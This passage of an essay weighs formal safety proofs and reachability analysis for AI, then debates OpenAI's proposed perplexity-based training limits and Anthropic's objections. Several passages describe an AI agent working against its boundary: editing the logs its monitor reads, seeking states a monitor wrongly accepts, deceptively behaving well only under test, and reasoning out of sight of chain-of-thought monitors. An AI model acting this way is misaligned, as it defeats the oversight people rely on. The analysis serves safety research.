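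The history of vehicles supports the first point. The X-62's measured load exceeded its limits even though the model ruled that out, and false sensor readings made the protections on Qantas Flight 72 dangerous. But that history also shows that proofs about imperfect models can be useful when engineers measure the mismatch between the model and the vehicle and leave a margin for it. David Manheim made a similar reply in 2024, citing the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules, whose assumptions engineers can test one by one.

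Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee weakens as the model becomes less reliable. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. With ε at 0.1%, this lower bound is 99% over ten steps and 37% over a thousand. An F-16 recovery takes seconds, but a chatbot's influence on a lonely user can extend over thousands of messages, and the guarantee is very weak over that many steps.

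They also reply that the worst scenarios involve an AI that carries out complicated plans reliably, and that if an AI can predict the world that well, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This inference seems hasty. A safety proof has to cover every plan, but an attacker needs only one that works and can choose one that avoids whatever it finds hard to predict. The attacker's knowledge may also be stored in a neural network in a form that no human can audit.

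They also point out that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Dickson's objection is strongest against anyone who presents a proof as a guarantee about the real world, and much weaker against a proof that comes with a list of assumptions to check. For delusions, though, that list would have to cover most of what psychiatrists don't yet know about them.

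### An AI that works against its boundary

A capable AI system might try to evade its limits, whereas an aircraft doesn't try to hit the ground. Control theorists can reply that reachability analysis already assumes an opponent who always makes the worst possible move, like the pursuer in the two-aircraft game.

The reply is correct for an opponent whose moves have known limits. If the pursuer's speed were unlimited, it could catch the evader from anywhere, and no state would be safe. Engineers can impose comparable limits on an AI agent, for example by running it on a computer that has no network connection and permits only 20 listed commands. But an agent with an email account can ask a person to do something that nobody has listed.

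The game also assumes that the pursuer can't tamper with the evader's instruments. An AI agent that can edit the log its monitor reads could report a healthy bank balance while emptying the account. A designer can model sensor errors as a disturbance only if the errors are bounded, and an agent that can write any number into the log can make them arbitrarily large.

Testing gives less protection against an opponent that searches for weaknesses than against the weather. Suppose a monitor wrongly accepts one state in a thousand. A gust of wind will seldom put the vehicle in one of those states, but an agent looking for a way past the monitor may go straight to one. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly note that a measure can track harm well under normal conditions but stop tracking it once a system optimises against the measure, an effect that economists call Goodhart's law. They also warn that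 a deceptive system might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts.

A worst-case proof is therefore still valuable if the agent can act only through channels the filter controls. A bank can enforce this condition for a payment system, but an AI that talks to millions of people can also act through those people, and the filter does not control what they do.

### Cheaper proofs

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged that formal guarantees were very expensive even for simple software, because few people can write the proofs. They expected AI to take over much of this work. The AI needn't be reliable as long as a reliable program checks its proofs, and the same is true of a method that searches for barrier certificates.

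In 2026, AI systems produced computer-checked proofs of some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Proofs about software and vehicles should become cheaper too, which weakens the old objection that they are too expensive.

Mathematicians had stated those problems exactly, often decades earlier, but nobody has exactly defined a delusion or the loss of human control. If the failure set is wrong, even a fast prover will prove the wrong theorem. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that AI can help with this too, by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two candidate specifications differ. For a bank account, such a case might be a refund that arrives a day late, and the account holder can decide what should happen. For harmful advice, an AI could produce thousands of disputed cases, but people would still have to settle them.

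### Perplexity as an agreed number

Even if no one can define loss of control, developers could agree on a number that stands in for the danger. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text it hasn't seen (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

Suppose the next three tokens of a text are "the", "cat" and "sat", and a model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 before seeing each one. Their product is 1/64. The cube root is 1/4, and perplexity is its inverse, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, here 1.39, and call it log-perplexity or loss.

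overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the figures that OpenAI released. Converted on the assumption that they are natural logarithms, they look like this:

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the right token (geometric mean) | Reported for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics |
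| 0.70 | 2.01 | 50% | The start of a range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities |

GPT-3.5 and a model capable of groundbreaking mathematics differ by only ten percentage points in average probability, so a limit on average probability would have to be precise to the second decimal place to be useful.

Under a proposal from OpenAI, developers would commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). One such milestone might be a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of trouble in the reasoning that a model writes out. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, doesn't say where the first limit should be (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for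 industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Perplexity has advantages as a boundary. It takes modest computing to measure, it doesn't saturate as ordinary tests do, and there is evidence that it bears on oversight. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects results showing that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing out their reasoning. A falling score therefore suggests that monitors that read the written reasoning will miss more.

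Comparing laboratories is harder. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.75. With a minimum allowed loss of 0.80 per token, only the second model would violate the limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this example, but the laboratories would also have to use the same test text and keep it out of their training data.

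*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that perplexity doesn't always favour the more accurate model. For example, on four yes-or-no questions, a model that gives every right answer a probability of 0.51 gets all four right and has a perplexity of 1.96. A model that gives three of the right answers a probability of 0.9 and the fourth 0.4 gets one wrong but has a lower perplexity of 1.36.

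### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomes loss as a research tool and offers to collaborate on shared measures, but he objects to basing a limit on it, mainly because loss covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards.

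*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, a Chinese news site, 2026) reports the scores that Kaplan gives for OpenAI's models on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) gives the losses. The last column applies a made-up limit of 0.89.

| Model | Loss | Ability score | Past a limit of 0.89? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 | no |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 | no |
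| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 | no |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | yes |

The limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through two more capable models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all the progress of those years.

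Kaplan also thinks developers could easily evade the limit. According to 凤凰网, he argues that changes in training can make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. He also worries that a cap would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) includes another point from the same reply, that laboratories could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

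Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, among open models that reason before answering, ability at a fixed perplexity has risen 52% as fast as the ability of the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading laboratories, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially once a cap gives everyone a reason to work on methods it doesn't restrict. Even so, halving the speed would greatly help people who need time to build better monitors.

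Kaplan would track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how far AI is speeding up AI research, alongside loss. That would close the largest gap, but these measures are harder to define. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, faced the same difficulty with a limit on the computing power that companies use to improve AI. They want a definition that companies cannot evade by relabelling their work and that reasonable experts would apply in the same way. They note that counting everything a company does would meet both requirements but leave no room for safety research. They therefore choose a narrower definition that still errs towards counting too much, as an engineer does when over-approximating an unsafe set.

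### What crossing the limit would mean

A model whose loss falls below the limit is unlike a vehicle that has left its safe set, because the model hasn't done any harm and harm hasn't become unavoidable. Loss is a property of the model, but the danger also depends on where the model runs and what it can reach. The same model could sit on a disconnected computer or run as 10,000 agents with passwords.

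A speed limit for a car makes sense only together with a figure for braking. Pachocki's proposal has the right form because it ties the limit to the ability to monitor AI. But no formula like v²/16, the car's braking distance, gives the amount of monitoring that a model with a loss of 0.70 needs. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Without such predictions, the first limit can only be a cautious guess.

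The permitted region isn't a safe set either. A developer can easily keep a model's loss above the limit by ending pretraining, but the danger can still grow while the loss stays the same, as may have happened between GPT-4o and o3.

Recovery would depend on how soon the developer acted. During training, it could stop the run and return to an earlier saved version. This is dependable as long as the newer version has no outside connections and nobody has copied it. After release, the developer could withdraw access and shut down its own copies, but not those that someone had stolen or downloaded. It also could not undo what the model had already done, and its researchers would still know how to build it. Any rival that had crossed the same limit would have to return to an earlier version too. Developers could at least rehearse the first steps of recovery and measure how long it takes to halt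 every copy they control, much as test pilots flew the F-16 toward the ground to test its automatic pull-up.
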